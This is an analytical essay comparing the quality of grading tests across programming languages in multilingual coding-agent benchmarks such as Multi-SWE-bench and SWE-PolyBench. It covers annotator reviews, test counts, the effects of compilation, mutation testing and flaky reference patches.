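*Multi-SWE-bench* recruited developers to check 2,456 candidate tasks in Java, TypeScript, JavaScript, Go, Rust, C and C++, and published the results for each language. Java had the lowest share of tasks whose tests were rated too poor to keep, at 10 percent, and JavaScript had the highest, at 39 percent. The review did not cover Python. OpenAI's figures for Python come from different reviewers who followed different rules, so comparing them with these results requires some recalculation.

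### Two annotators and one agreed score

The 68 annotators were outsourced workers with a relevant degree and at least two years' experience in the language they reviewed. They had an hour of training, whereas OpenAI's annotators had to pass a test on 50 labelled tasks. Two annotators scored each task independently, then reviewed each other's answers and agreed on a single label. An internal team of 14 experienced engineers wrote reference answers and checked that the annotations for each language were at least 80 percent accurate.

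In the questionnaire, annotators could flag a task for a serious issue, and they scored the clarity of the issue description and the "coverage of unit tests" from 0 to 3. A task stayed in the benchmark if it had no flag and scored 2 or 3 on both.

Multi-SWE-bench's scale is the reverse of OpenAI's, where 2 and 3 mark serious defects. Someone who read its scores on OpenAI's scale would conclude that 90 percent of the Java tasks had bad tests, when the annotators had approved 90 percent.

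The table gives percentages calculated from the paper's counts, which add up to 2,455, one fewer than the number in its text. The three score columns exclude tasks with a serious flag because the paper doesn't report scores for them.

| Language | Candidates | Serious flag | Issue text scored 0 or 1 | Tests scored 0 or 1 | Tests scored 3 | Tasks kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Java | 156 | 6% | 3% | 10% | 78% | 128 (82%) |
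| C++ | 169 | 4% | 4% | 17% | 55% | 129 (76%) |
| Rust | 339 | 3% | 7% | 22% | 55% | 239 (71%) |
| Go | 605 | 4% | 3% | 25% | 49% | 428 (71%) |
| TypeScript | 390 | 2% | 16% | 28% | 37% | 224 (57%) |
| C | 206 | 3% | 3% | 34% | 25% | 128 (62%) |
| JavaScript | 590 | 1% | 1% | 39% | 9% | 356 (60%) |
| All | 2,455 | 3% | 5% | 28% | 38% | 1,632 (66%) |

The differences in test scores are too large to be sampling error. The standard error is about 2.5 points for Java's 10 percent and about 2 points for JavaScript's 39 percent.

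Most of the spread between languages comes from tests that annotators found doubtful (a score of 1) rather than hopeless (a score of 0). The share of tasks whose tests got a 1 ranges from 3 percent in Java to 29 percent in JavaScript, while the share that got a 0 is between 4 and 9 percent in every language.

The languages also rank differently depending on the review item. Java has the best test scores but the largest number of serious flags, while JavaScript has the worst test scores and the fewest serious flags. TypeScript stands out for its share of unclear issue texts, at 16 percent.

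The paper cites this review as confirmation that all its repositories have strong test coverage. That is a generous reading for JavaScript, where only 9 percent of tasks got the top score for tests.

### Thin tests or over-strict ones

How these defects would affect agents' scores depends on what the annotators meant by a low "coverage" score. On OpenAI's question, a bad score meant over-strict tests, which lower agents' scores. Programmers normally use "coverage" for how much of the code's behaviour the tests exercise, so a low coverage score could instead mean that the tests check too little, which raises agents' scores.

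Some evidence supports the second meaning. In *SWE-bench-java*, an earlier Java benchmark from the same project, Zan, Huang and colleagues (2024) say their version of the question is about how comprehensively the tests evaluate potential solutions. But they also say they followed OpenAI's guidelines, so their annotators may have had both ideas in mind.

Tests are often over-strict because they require something the issue left out, so annotators looking for over-strict tests should have failed many of the same tasks on both scales. This happened in Python, where at least 81 percent of the tasks that OpenAI's annotators marked down for their issue text also had a bad score for their tests, compared with 61 percent of all tasks.

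In Multi-SWE-bench, the number of tasks kept implies that 33 tasks failed on both issue clarity and tests. That is 27 percent of the 122 tasks with unclear issue texts, close to the 28 percent of all tasks that failed on tests. Without TypeScript, the share is 38 percent (23 of 61), so there is some overlap, but much less than in Python. The annotators were therefore probably judging how thin the tests were at least part of the time. If so, JavaScript's poor test scores could mean that agents' JavaScript results are too high.

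### Each language had its own reviewers and projects

Annotators worked in the language they knew, so each language had a different group. ByteDance assigned annotators in proportion to the workload, which would give Java about four people and JavaScript about 16. A strict group would make its language's tests look bad even if those tests were no worse than the others.

Some scores suggest that the groups used the scales differently. The JavaScript group gave the top clarity score to 97 percent of issue texts, while the C++ group gave it to 37 percent. Differences in how clearly JavaScript and C++ users write are unlikely to explain the whole gap.

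The annotators' difficulty estimates show a similar pattern. They judged that 68 percent of the JavaScript tasks in the final benchmark would take more than an hour to fix, compared with 29 percent of the TypeScript tasks. Yet the reference patches for these hard tasks average 92 lines in JavaScript and 807 in TypeScript. The JavaScript annotators may have been quicker to call a task hard. But large patches can also consist of easy, repetitive edits, as in some Rust tasks described in the paper.

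A group could pass the accuracy check with up to 20 percent of its labels wrong, so its failure rate could be up to 20 points too high or too low. Suppose a quarter of the tasks in both Java and JavaScript really had bad tests. The Java group would then have missed defects in about 15 percent of its tasks, and the JavaScript group would have wrongly failed about 14 percent. Both groups would still have passed the check. This is an extreme case, because all of a group's errors would have to go in the same direction, but smaller biases could account for part of the spread in failure rates between languages.

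Tasks in different languages also come from different projects, and a single project often supplies most of a language's tasks. GitHub's command-line tool supplies 93 percent of the Go tasks that remained after the review. The user-interface library Material UI supplies 78 percent of the TypeScript tasks, and the web framework Svelte supplies 76 percent of the JavaScript ones. The review's JavaScript result may therefore reflect how Svelte's developers write tests more than it reflects the language. ByteDance has published its annotation results, so other researchers could check whether projects within one language differ as much as the languages do.

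Two reviews of tasks in the same language can remove very different shares of them. For SWE-bench-java, ten developers with Java experience screened 137 tasks and removed 34 percent, leaving 91. The Multi-SWE-bench review removed only 18 percent of its Java candidates. Both reviews followed OpenAI's guidelines and used similar rules for keeping a task, although SWE-bench-java used OpenAI's direction of scoring. The six projects behind the 91 SWE-bench-java tasks also supply 78 of the 128 Java tasks in Multi-SWE-bench.

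The two sets of candidates were not identical, so one may have been better than the other. Still, a 16-point difference arose within a single language. In Multi-SWE-bench, the removal rates for Java and TypeScript differ by 25 points, the largest difference between any two languages.

### What remains after the screening

The builders removed the tasks that failed, so the 10 and 39 percent describe the candidate tasks, not the final benchmark. Some of the difference probably remains in the final benchmark, though. Among JavaScript tasks whose tests were good enough to keep, 85 percent got a 2 and 15 percent got a 3, while in Java 13 percent got a 2. If a 2 here matches a 1 on OpenAI's scale, most of the remaining JavaScript tasks have tests that could reject an unusual but correct solution.

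Reviewers also miss defects, and they miss more in languages where more tasks are defective. Suppose annotators in every language catch 80 percent of the tasks with bad tests and wrongly fail 10 percent of the others. The correction formula from the error model then implies that 41 percent of the JavaScript candidates had bad tests, and fewer than 1 percent of the Java ones. About 13 percent of the JavaScript tasks that passed screening would have bad tests, compared with almost none of the Java tasks.

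If all those remaining tests rejected every correct patch, an agent that solved every task would score about 13 points lower in JavaScript than in Java. If the tests were instead too weak to catch wrong patches, each wrong patch an agent submitted for those tasks would raise its JavaScript score. These error rates are invented to illustrate how a review can remove most of the bad tasks and still leave a difference between languages.

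ByteDance released Multi-SWE-RL, a set of 4,723 tasks in the same seven languages, for training models by reinforcement learning. It built them the same way as the benchmark but skipped this manual review. If they resemble the benchmark's candidates, about a third, or roughly 1,600, would have failed it. The model's reward depends on the tests, so thin tests would reward wrong patches and over-strict ones would penalize correct patches.

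### Putting the scores on OpenAI's rule

Across the seven languages, 28 percent of tasks failed review because of their tests and 5 percent because of their issue text. In OpenAI's review of Python tasks, the figures were 61 and 38 percent. OpenAI kept the worst of three scores for each task, so the difference may overstate how much worse the Python tasks were.

If Multi-SWE-bench's agreed label is what a single annotator would have given, and annotators judge independently, OpenAI's rule would raise the 28 percent for tests to 62 percent and the 5 percent for issue text to 15 percent.

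Neither assumption is quite right. Annotators tend to notice the same problems and make the same mistakes, so a third opinion is less likely to add a new flag. An agreed label can also be stricter or more lenient than one person's label, depending on how the two annotators settled their disagreements. The table shows what OpenAI's rule would give under several assumptions.

| Assumption about the Multi-SWE-bench labels | Bad tests under OpenAI's rule | Unclear issue text under OpenAI's rule |
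|---|---|---|
| Same as one annotator's; annotators independent | 62% | 15% |
| Same as one annotator's; annotators agree about as much as OpenAI's did | 47% | 12% |
| A task fails if either annotator objects; annotators independent | 39% | 8% |
| A task fails only if both annotators object; annotators independent | 89% | 54% |
| *OpenAI's result for Python* | *61%* | *38%* |

The second row uses a beta-binomial model, a standard way to describe judges whose opinions are correlated. The correlations are 0.41 for tests and 0.22 for issue text, based on the agreement Oliva and colleagues calculated among OpenAI's annotators.

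The difference in rules could therefore explain all or only part of the gap in test scores. If opinions were correlated, 14 of the 33 points would remain unexplained. The gap in issue text is harder to explain this way. Only the fourth row reaches Python's 38 percent, and it also predicts bad tests in 89 percent of tasks, far more than OpenAI found in Python. Something besides the rule probably made the Python issues look worse. OpenAI's annotators may have been stricter, or the Python issues may have been vaguer.

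The averages hide large differences among the seven languages. Under the assumptions in the first row, the share of tasks with bad tests would be 28 percent in Java, 58 percent in Go, 63 percent in TypeScript and 77 percent in JavaScript. Python's 61 percent falls between Go and TypeScript. The share with vague issue text would be 41 percent in TypeScript, slightly above Python, and 20 percent or less in the other six languages. These reviews therefore give no reason to think that vague issues are generally more common outside Python, and they don't show that tests are generally worse there.

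### Lighter checks in two other benchmarks

Rashid and colleagues decided that annotating every issue in SWE-PolyBench by hand would not scale, so they relied on fixed rules. They started with 377,300 pull requests in Java, JavaScript, TypeScript and Python. One rule removes a task if its tests check the contents of a new file created by the reference patch, because a correct solution might use a different file or function name.

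This rule applies the same way to all four languages and targets a common cause of false rejections, but it covers only new files. In the invented shop library, it would catch `NegativeStockError` only if the developer had defined it in a new file.

Rashid and colleagues also had a language model classify the issue texts by how fully they described the problem and how much they revealed about the solution. Results were similar across the four languages. They gave the model the issue and the reference patch but not the repository, so its classifications don't account for whether an agent could find the missing details in the code.

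SWE-PolyBench also has a "verified" subset. The dataset card by Rashid and colleagues lists 113 Python, 100 JavaScript, 100 TypeScript and 69 Java tasks. The subset includes 57 percent of the full benchmark's Python tasks and 42 percent of its Java tasks. This difference doesn't establish that a larger share of the Java tasks was defective, because the card does not describe how anyone verified the tasks or whether they considered all of them. Judging by the round numbers for JavaScript and TypeScript, the builders also seem to have stopped at 100, so the size of the subset doesn't measure quality.

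The verification also missed at least one task with flaky tests. The file history of Amazon Science's *SWE-PolyBench_Verified* shows that a later update removed it.

For SWE-bench Multilingual, Kabir Khandpur screened candidate tasks using a web app that showed each issue beside its pull request. He rejected tasks if the issue lacked detail or the tests ruled out valid solutions. He also rejected tasks if the pull request dealt with several issues at once or didn't follow the approach proposed in the issue. In these last two cases, the tests can require something that wasn't requested in the issue.

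Khandpur applied the same criteria to all nine languages, so differences between groups of reviewers should affect his selection less than they affect Multi-SWE-bench. But he did not publish how many issues he rejected in each language, so readers can't calculate defect rates from his screening. The benchmark also contains no Python tasks. Differences between its scores and those on SWE-bench Verified may therefore reflect differences between Khandpur's judgement and that of OpenAI's annotators, as well as differences between languages.

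Khandpur concedes a bias towards small changes, and this bias could affect languages unequally. If a project's larger changes tend to come with vague issues, strict screening will leave mostly its easy tasks, while a project with careful issue writers will keep more of its hard ones. The second project's language would then look harder for agents, even if both projects' tests were equally good.

Some candidates are removed before anyone reads an issue. Khandpur discarded about 30 percent of the repositories because he couldn't build them locally or because building or testing took too long. Zan and colleagues began with 1,979 Java pull requests and could compile the project for only 308. Of these, only the 137 that had at least one fail-to-pass test and no test that the fix broke went to human reviewers. A benchmark's tests are therefore likely to come from projects that are unusually easy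 to build and run, so the tests may be better than is typical for the language.

While adapting the method to Java, Zan and colleagues also found an error in the original SWE-bench collection script. The script sometimes chose the wrong starting version of a repository because it did not distinguish between branches. They corrected this for their own benchmark. A reviewer who read only the issue and the tests would have been unlikely to notice this error.

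### One procedure for Python and five other languages

*AutoCodeBench* (Chou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used the same review procedure for Python, C++, Java, JavaScript, Go and Shell, so Python can be compared with the other languages without converting one team's scoring rule into another's. The benchmark consists of short programming problems written by language models, so it provides no direct evidence about the tests in real projects.

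A model first writes a working solution based on a piece of real code, along with inputs to test it. The system runs the solution on these inputs to get the expected outputs, and the model turns the inputs and outputs into tests. Finally, the model writes a problem description to fit the solution and tests.

Six annotators judged whether the tests for each problem were correct and matched its description. They accepted 87.6 percent of the problems overall.

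| Language | Problems judged valid | Problems judged faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Python | 83.5% | 16.5% |
| Java | 86.0% | 14.0% |
| Go | 86.0% | 14.0% |
| C++ | 88.0% | 12.0% |
| JavaScript | 89.0% | 11.0% |
| Shell | 93.3% | 6.7% |

Python has the highest percentage of faulty problems, which suggests that bad tests are not mainly a problem of other languages. But most of the differences are small. If the annotators reviewed all of the benchmark's roughly 190 problems in each of these languages, each percentage has a standard error of about two to three points, and only the difference between Python and Shell is clearly larger than chance would produce.

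The most common fault was an incomplete description. Some tests called a function or class that the description didn't name, and others required particular wording for unusual inputs. Human reviewers found the same faults in SWE-bench's Python tasks, but here they appeared even though the instructions required the model to name every function and class the tests used.

Chou and colleagues told the annotators to accept tests that left out some boundary cases, so the percentages mostly measure how often tests reject correct solutions. The annotators also saw a critique of each problem by DeepSeek-R1 before giving their verdict. If DeepSeek-R1 was better at finding faults in Python problems, the annotators probably reported more faults there.

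Python's lower figure could also result from how Chou and colleagues filtered out easy problems. They removed any problem that a weaker model, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, solved in all ten attempts. The model usually fails problems with faulty tests, so those problems stay in and the filter raises their share of the total.

The filter removed about 25 percent of the Python problems. If 12 of every 100 had faulty tests and the filter kept all 12, they would make up 16 percent of the remaining 75. In a language where the weaker model solved only 10 of every 100 problems every time, the same 12 would make up 13 percent of the remaining 90. Chou and colleagues believe that this model struggles with less common languages, in which they include Shell, so the filter may have removed fewer sound problems there. Python could then end up with a larger share of faulty problems than Shell even if the original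 tests were equally good in both.

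## What the test suites contain in each language

ByteDance's reviewers gave JavaScript the lowest scores for test coverage and Java the highest. The released datasets list the tests a patch has to pass, which allows a check that doesn't depend on reviewers' judgement. If tests outside Python were thin, tasks in other languages might have fewer fail-to-pass tests than Python tasks do.

SWE-bench Multilingual, which has no Python tasks, averages 1.44 fail-to-pass tests per task, according to a comparison by Dobrovolskii and colleagues. If every task has at least one such test, as the method requires, more than half have exactly one. SWE-bench Verified, which is all Python, averages about 3.0, a weighted mean of figures in *Multi-SWE-bench*.

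Other benchmarks do not follow this pattern. Longtail-SWE also has no Python tasks, yet it averages 24.0 fail-to-pass tests. SWE-Bench Pro, which mixes Python with three other languages, averages 14.4. Both were built to favour larger changes, which usually come with more tests. The tests in SWE-bench Multilingual are not especially short either. Developers added 39 lines of tests per task and 29 lines for the fix.

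### Two counts of the same tasks

Multi-SWE-bench allows a comparison by language, and its paper also gives figures for the 500 Python tasks of SWE-bench Verified. In *MULTI-SWT-BENCH*, Kusama, Nakashima and colleagues (2026) turned the 2,132 tasks from both benchmarks into one in which agents write tests that reproduce an issue. They checked the tasks by running only the developers' tests that came with each fix.

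The table gives the average number of tests per task. The first three columns are weighted averages from *Multi-SWE-bench*.

| Language | Fail-to-pass | None-to-pass | Pass-to-pass | Fail-to-pass as counted by Kusama and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 3.0 | 0 | 120 | 2.2 |
| Java | 48.1 | 124 | 229 | 22.5 |
| TypeScript | 2.5 | 650 | 4,511 | 16.3 |
| JavaScript | 4.6 | 1 | 3,773 | 4.6 |
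| Go | 2.7 | 31 | 1,907 | 12.9 |
| Rust | 2.0 | 283 | 355 | 75.8 |
| C | 1.4 | 250 | 643 | 31.1 |
| C++ | 0.1 | 29 | 21 | 18.2 |

The two counts of fail-to-pass tests differ for nearly every language. C++ has almost none in the first column and 18 in the last. Python ranks in the upper half of the first column but lowest in the last. Both counts cover mostly the same tasks, except in Rust, where Kusama and colleagues dropped half because the developers' tests did not give a usable result.

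Most of the disagreement probably comes from differences in how tests that give no result are recorded. *Multi-SWE-bench* gives them a separate status, whereas Kusama and colleagues recognise only pass and fail, so they presumably count a test that never ran as a failure. Python's zero in the none-to-pass column is also partly due to how results are recorded, since SWE-bench's records have no separate status for these tests either.

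All seven other languages exceed Python in fail-to-pass and none-to-pass tests combined, and also in the count by Kusama and colleagues. In fail-to-pass tests alone, shown in the first column, only Java and JavaScript exceed Python's 3.0. At first sight, the length of the test patch doesn't suggest sparser tests in the other languages either. Kusama and colleagues report an average of 24 changed lines in Python and between 79 and 294 in the others.

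But the fixes outside Python are also much longer. In *Multi-SWE-bench*, the ratio of test length to average fix length is about 1.7 lines of tests per line of fix in Python, 1.3 in JavaScript, 1.2 in Go, between 0.7 and 0.9 in Java, C and C++, and less than 0.5 in TypeScript and Rust. A few enormous patches distort these averages, and some of the "test" lines are stored sample data. Still, large changes outside Python may have relatively thin tests.

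### Why the number of tests says little about their strength

What counts as one test depends on the test framework and on the program that reads its log. Python's pytest can run one test function on 20 inputs and report 20 results. Go developers often put the inputs in a table and loop over them, and the log then shows one result unless each input has its own named subtest. Some C++ projects report a whole test program as a single test, which may be why the formatting library fmt has only about 19 recorded tests per task.

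A single test result can also cover many checks. Catch2, a C++ testing framework that supplies 12 tasks in Multi-SWE-bench, has a test that runs much of the project's suite and compares the combined output with a saved copy. In an example from Kusama and colleagues, that output summarised 409 test cases and 2,208 checks. An agent added new tests, all of which passed after the fix, but they changed the output, so the comparison failed.

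In the invented `set_stock` example, ten tests that each call the function with -1 are weaker than one test that tries -1, -0.5 and a very large negative number.

A large test suite can also be unfair, because a single detail in one test can cause a correct patch to fail. *SWEPatchTest* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a task from SWE-bench Multilingual about Caddy, a web server written in Go. Caddy crashed at startup if its `default_bind` setting listed more than one network address. The official tests check the order of the addresses, which the issue never specifies, so a patch that uses all the right addresses in a different order could fail.

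### What happens when the tests don't compile

The largest distortion comes from compilation. Suppose the shop library were written in Rust, with 200 existing tests that the compiler builds into one program. The benchmark's builders would then see the following:

1. They apply the test patch to the old code. It adds one test, which refers to `NegativeStockError`.
2. The compiler finds no type of that name and stops. There is no program to run, so the log contains no result for any of the 201 tests.
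3. They add the reference patch, which defines the type. The program now builds, and all 201 tests pass.
4. They compare the two logs and record 201 none-to-pass tests, only one of which has anything to do with negative stock.

In Python, if the test function uses `NegativeStockError` in its body, that one test fails and the other 200 run as usual. If the test file imports the name at the top, none of the tests in that file can run, as in the Pylint task whose tests import `get_annotation`. By default, pytest then doesn't run the other files either, but it has an option to continue, and a grader can also run each file separately.

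Individual projects in *Multi-SWE-bench* fit this account.

| Project | Language | Tasks | Fail-to-pass | None-to-pass | Pass-to-pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| tokio | Rust | 25 | 0.0 | 287.4 | 26.6 |
| nlohmann/json | C++ | 55 | 0.0 | 42.9 | 26.5 |
| fmt | C++ | 41 | 0.0 | 9.3 | 9.3 |
| simdjson | C++ | 20 | 0.0 | 41.5 | 18.6 |
| jackson-core | Java | 18 | 85.6 | 0.0 | 2.0 |
| GitHub CLI | Go | 397 | 2.9 | 31.0 | 1,997.0 |
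| Material UI | TypeScript | 174 | 2.3 | 836.8 | 5,001.3 |
| Vue | TypeScript | 48 | 3.0 | 0.0 | 2,920.4 |

In tokio, a library for running many tasks at once, 92 percent of the tests that pass after the fix had no result before it. In jackson-core, which reads and writes JSON data, nearly all the tests also changed status, but the log parser had recorded them as failures before the fix.

How many tests a missing name disables depends on how the project builds its tests. Go compiles tests one package at a time, so a missing name in GitHub's command-line tool disables only the tests in that package, and 98 percent of the suite still runs. Of the two TypeScript projects, Material UI has hundreds of none-to-pass tests per task and Vue has none, so the effect depends as much on the project's tools as on the language.

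*Multi-SWE-bench* says only that some tests may be disabled or omitted after a patch. It does not attribute the missing results to failed builds. That explanation is an inference, but two other pieces of evidence support it.

None-to-pass tests become more common as tasks get harder. In TypeScript, the average number rises from 0 in easy tasks to 214 in medium ones and 1,980 in hard ones. It also rises from easy to hard in Java, Go, Rust, C and C++, but not in JavaScript. Larger fixes more often introduce new functions, and their tests call those functions.

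Longtail-SWE required tests to compile and run both before and after the reference patch was applied. Dobrovolskii and colleagues report that their logs indicate the older SWE-rebench V2 procedure had lost tasks because the test patch wouldn't compile on the old code, and that repairing those tests recovered the tasks. Usable tasks rose from 6 to 86 in Kotlin, from 2 to 78 in Scala and from 9 to 54 in Swift.

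All three languages are statically typed, so the compiler checks names and types before anything runs. In Longtail-SWE, the number of usable tasks grew fourfold across the seven statically typed languages and 2.8-fold across the six others. Compilation accounts for only part of the increase, because the new procedure also admitted more kinds of candidates.

Some of the figures are too uniform for compilation alone to explain. Many fmt fixes presumably changed the behaviour of existing functions. Their tests should have compiled, run and failed before the fix, so the average number of fail-to-pass tests should be above 0.0. The log parser may be missing some failures and recording them as no result.

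The Java counts are similarly odd, with six of the nine projects, which have 78 tasks in total, averaging exactly 2.0 pass-to-pass tests per task. If the old tests had kept running in even one jackson-core task, that project's average would be several times higher. Either every test patch in all six projects broke the build, or the grading software counts nearly all tests as failed after a single failure.

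### What this means for grading

Most none-to-pass tests don't exercise the fix. In TypeScript, about 652 tests per task go from failing or missing to passing, but only about 16 of them came with the fix (both counts cover the same 224 tasks). The others were already in the project and had temporarily stopped running. In C, about 31 of 252 came with the fix. Even the counts of 16 and 31 include some old tests that share a file with a new one.

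The old tests can still catch new breakage, as pass-to-pass tests do, but they don't check whether the patch resolves the issue. A long list of none-to-pass tests therefore doesn't show that the grading is thorough.

If an agent solves the problem correctly but calls its new error type `InvalidStockError`, the Rust build fails and all 201 tests fail with it. In Python, only one test would fail. The score is the same in both languages because a patch must pass every required test, so the build failure does not by itself create extra false rejections.

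Compilation can also make tests more likely to reject a correct fix. A compiler checks types as well as names. Suppose the fix adds a function `restock`, and the developer's version takes a 32-bit integer while the agent's takes a 64-bit one. In Rust, a test that passes a 32-bit variable won't compile against the agent's version, even though the behaviour is the same. The Python equivalent would run. Code that isn't part of any required test also has to compile. If the benchmark's builders exclude a flaky test from the required list but leave it in the file, it can still stop the build by using a name the agent didn't choose.

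*Multi-SWE-bench* also accepts tests that give no result before the fix, whereas Jimenez and colleagues tried to filter out tasks whose tests fail because of missing names. A larger share of *Multi-SWE-bench* tasks may therefore depend on the developer's choice of names. The counts don't measure that share, because an issue sometimes states the new function's name, which makes the test fair.

None-to-pass tests may also accept incorrect fixes. They didn't run on the old code, so there is no evidence that they can detect the bug, whereas a normal fail-to-pass test ran on that code and failed. *Multi-SWE-bench* reports that the builders discarded every pull request without at least one test that failed and then passed. Yet fmt, nlohmann/json and simdjson, which supply 116 of the 129 C++ tasks, average 0.0 such tests, so the builders must have accepted none-to-pass tests as evidence.

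The builders could fill this gap by adding empty versions of the missing functions and types to the old code, so that the tests compile, and checking which tests still fail. In the shop library, they would define `NegativeStockError` but never raise it. The 200 old tests would pass again, and the new one should fail. If the new test passed, an agent could pass the task just by adding the name.

### Measuring strength by planting bugs

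Mutation testing measures the strength of tests more directly than counting them. A tool makes a small change to working code, such as replacing "less than" with "less than or equal to", and runs the tests on the altered version, called a mutant. If a test fails, it has "killed" the mutant. The share of mutants killed is the mutation score, or kill rate, and a low score suggests that the tests are weak.

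*The Quality of Claude AI-authored Python Tests Is Not Weaker Than Human-authored* (2026) compares tests written by an AI model with developers' tests from two Python projects, the web framework Django and the data library pandas. The developers' tests killed between 45 and 50 percent of the mutants. Many tasks in SWE-bench Verified come from Django, but these figures cover its tests in general, not those used for grading.

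According to the same paper, kill rates have no validated absolute scale, so it is hard to say how bad it is that half the planted bugs survived. Among test suites of equal size, kill rate is only weakly linked to the detection of real bugs. A higher rate is still a reason to rank one suite above another, so a comparison between languages would be useful even if the individual percentages meant little.

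Several multilingual projects use mutants or similar methods, but they measure tests written by AI models:

- Le Quang, Cao Van and colleagues (2026), in *XREPOTEST*, calculate mutation scores for tests that 14 language models wrote for projects in languages including Go, Rust and Ruby.
- Kusama and colleagues measure how much of the changed code the generated tests run, and do not use mutants.
- Lu and colleagues check generated tests against more than 82,000 patches, but they use the official tests to decide which patches are correct. If an official test is wrong, their labels are wrong too.

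Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Mutation*, come closest to what is needed. They had an AI agent plant realistic bugs in the reference patches of SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Multilingual, which together cover ten languages. But they kept a buggy patch, or mutant, only if it failed at least one of the developers' fail-to-pass tests, so by design the developers' tests catch every remaining mutant in every language.

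The mutants they rejected at that step would be more informative. If the agent planted a real bug and every fail-to-pass test still passed, those tests were too weak to detect it. The share of such mutants in each language would give a rough ranking of the developers' tests, once someone had removed the mutants that don't change what the code does.

Using one agent for all ten languages would also avoid differences between conventional tools. Python researchers mostly use cosmic-ray or mutmut, Java researchers often use PIT or Major, and different tools can plant different kinds of bug. These differences could create a gap between two languages' kill rates even if their tests were equally strong.

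## Rerunning the reference fix to find flaky and broken graders

The most direct way to check a task's grader is to apply the developers' own fix, called the reference patch, in the environment that ships with the benchmark and run the grader several times. If the patch fails every run, the grader is broken and would also reject a correct patch from an agent. If the result changes between runs, the task is flaky.

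In the error model, a broken grader has s = 0 for its task, and a flaky one has s between 0 and 1. Builders run the reference patch when they create a task, so each task worked at least once, on one machine. It can still fail elsewhere or later, because download servers disappear, libraries release new versions, and other people's machines have less memory. Rerunning the reference patch can't find over-strict tests, because the patch contains every detail they require. It also can't find thin tests, which only cause errors when a patch is wrong.

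### Python tasks fail the check too

*SWT-Bench* (2024), which turned SWE-bench into a benchmark for writing tests, found 311 tasks out of 2,294 (13.6 percent) whose reference patch caused grading errors or didn't pass reliably. In some Django tasks, web requests occasionally returned a server error, although the fix hadn't touched that code. In Sphinx, a documentation tool, the program that set up the tests blocked other tools the tests needed. Some SymPy tests were slow enough to time out.

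*Large Language Monkeys* (2024) studied how many more problems a model solves with many attempts, and graded each attempt repeatedly. In 34 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a 300-task selection, the same patch sometimes passed and sometimes failed. For these tasks, the researchers ran the tests 11 times and took the majority verdict. One more task, from Astropy, was flaky on some machines but not on theirs. They suspected its environment didn't fix the versions of the libraries it installed, so different machines could run different code.

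Fewer problems seem to remain in SWE-bench Verified. The 16 tasks that Epoch AI leaves out make up 3.2 percent of the benchmark.

### Four languages in one check

In *The Recall Trap*, Adkins and Trapaidze (2026) checked reference patches in Python and three other languages. They were comparing ways to choose code excerpts for a model's prompt and wanted to exclude tasks that no patch could pass. They used 500 SWE-PolyBench tasks, 125 per language, but checked only the 406 for which at least one of their two models had written a patch.

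The first round covered 303 tasks. The reference patch passed in 267 of them (88.1 percent), below the 95 percent minimum set in advance. Grading fewer tasks at the same time and allowing one retry raised the number to 280 (92.4 percent). The second round covered another 103 tasks, which only the stronger model had attempted, and the reference patch passed in 62. Altogether, 342 of the 406 reference patches passed. Without this check, an agent that solved every task would have scored about 84 percent.

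| Language | Tasks in the selection | Usable after the first round | Used to grade the stronger model | Not used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Java | 125 | 89 | 110 | 15 |
| JavaScript | 125 | 86 | 111 | 14 |
| Python | 125 | 80 | 79 | 46 |
| TypeScript | 125 | 25 | 37 | 88 |
| All | 500 | 280 | 337 | 163 |

The last column includes 64 tasks whose reference patch failed, 94 that neither model had attempted, and five whose grading hung during the main experiment, so it isn't a count of broken graders. The paper doesn't break these groups down by language, but the table shows that at most 15 Java tasks (12 percent) and 14 JavaScript tasks (11 percent) can have failed the check. At least 35 of the 64 failures were therefore in Python or TypeScript.

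Missing patches probably explain much of TypeScript's low number, since both models often failed to produce one there. They are a less convincing explanation for Python. The stronger model produced no patch for about 14 percent of the Python tasks in SWE-bench Verified. If the same was true here, it produced patches for about 108 Python tasks, and the reference patch failed on roughly a quarter of those. That would be at least twice the failure rate in Java or JavaScript. The estimate is rough because the two benchmarks contain different projects, but it does not support the idea that Python's graders are more reliable.

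### Faults of the benchmark and faults of the machine

Adkins and Trapaidze traced the first round's failures to particular projects:

- In tailwindcss, a tool for styling web pages, the grader misreads logs from Jest, a JavaScript test framework. It doesn't give credit for tests that passed.
- In transformers, a Python machine-learning library, the tests need to download a model from a server that no longer provides it.
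- In rocketmq, a Java messaging system, and the web framework Svelte, grading ran out of memory or the build was unstable.

The Jest fault is in the benchmark, so anyone who uses the published grader will get the same false rejections. The missing download also affects everyone, even though the task may have been sound when its builders first ran it. They could have prevented the problem by storing a copy of the model with the task.

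The memory failures depend more on the machine. Of the 36 tasks that failed at first, 13 passed after Adkins and Trapaidze reduced the load and allowed a retry, so overloading or chance had caused those failures. A team with more memory might never have seen them. The other 23 tasks failed because of changed dependencies, the parser fault, or other problems with tests and environments. That last group could include more machine faults, so at most 23 of the failures in that round were the benchmark's own fault.

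Adkins and Trapaidze had committed in advance to leaving the grader's code unchanged, so they excluded the tasks with the parser fault instead of repairing them. That was reasonable for their experiment. In a comparison between languages, though, the same fault would lower every agent's JavaScript score, and excluding the affected tasks could change the average difficulty of the JavaScript subset.

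The failure rate was 40 percent in the second round, compared with 8 percent at the end of the first. The second-round tasks were ones for which the weaker model had produced no patch. Perhaps large, complicated projects cause problems for both models and graders. If so, removing the broken tasks also removes some of the harder ones.

### Running the developers' tests in eight languages

Kusama and colleagues did a lighter version of this check by running the tests that came with each fix. They kept a task if at least one of these tests failed before the fix, all of them passed after it, and the results were reliable.

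| Language | Tasks checked | Tasks removed | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 500 | 26 | 5.2% |
| Java | 128 | 17 | 13.3% |
| TypeScript | 224 | 0 | 0% |
| JavaScript | 356 | 0 | 0% |
| Go | 428 | 3 | 0.7% |
| Rust | 239 | 119 | 49.8% |
| C | 128 | 1 | 0.8% |
| C++ | 129 | 3 | 2.3% |

Rust accounts for 119 of the 169 removals. The paper doesn't explain why, but it is possibly because Rust developers often write tests in the same file as the code they check. A script that separates tests from fixes by file path would put those tests in the reference patch, leaving few or none in the test patch. The high Rust figure may therefore be due more to how builders split pull requests than to flaky tests.

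The six languages other than Python and Rust lost 24 of 1,393 tasks, or 1.7 percent, compared with 5.2 percent for Python. Of the six, only Java had a higher rate than Python. But in some projects Multi-SWE-bench also requires patches to pass thousands of older tests, and this check did not run most of them, so a task can pass the check and still have a flaky grader.

### How builds and logs go wrong in different languages

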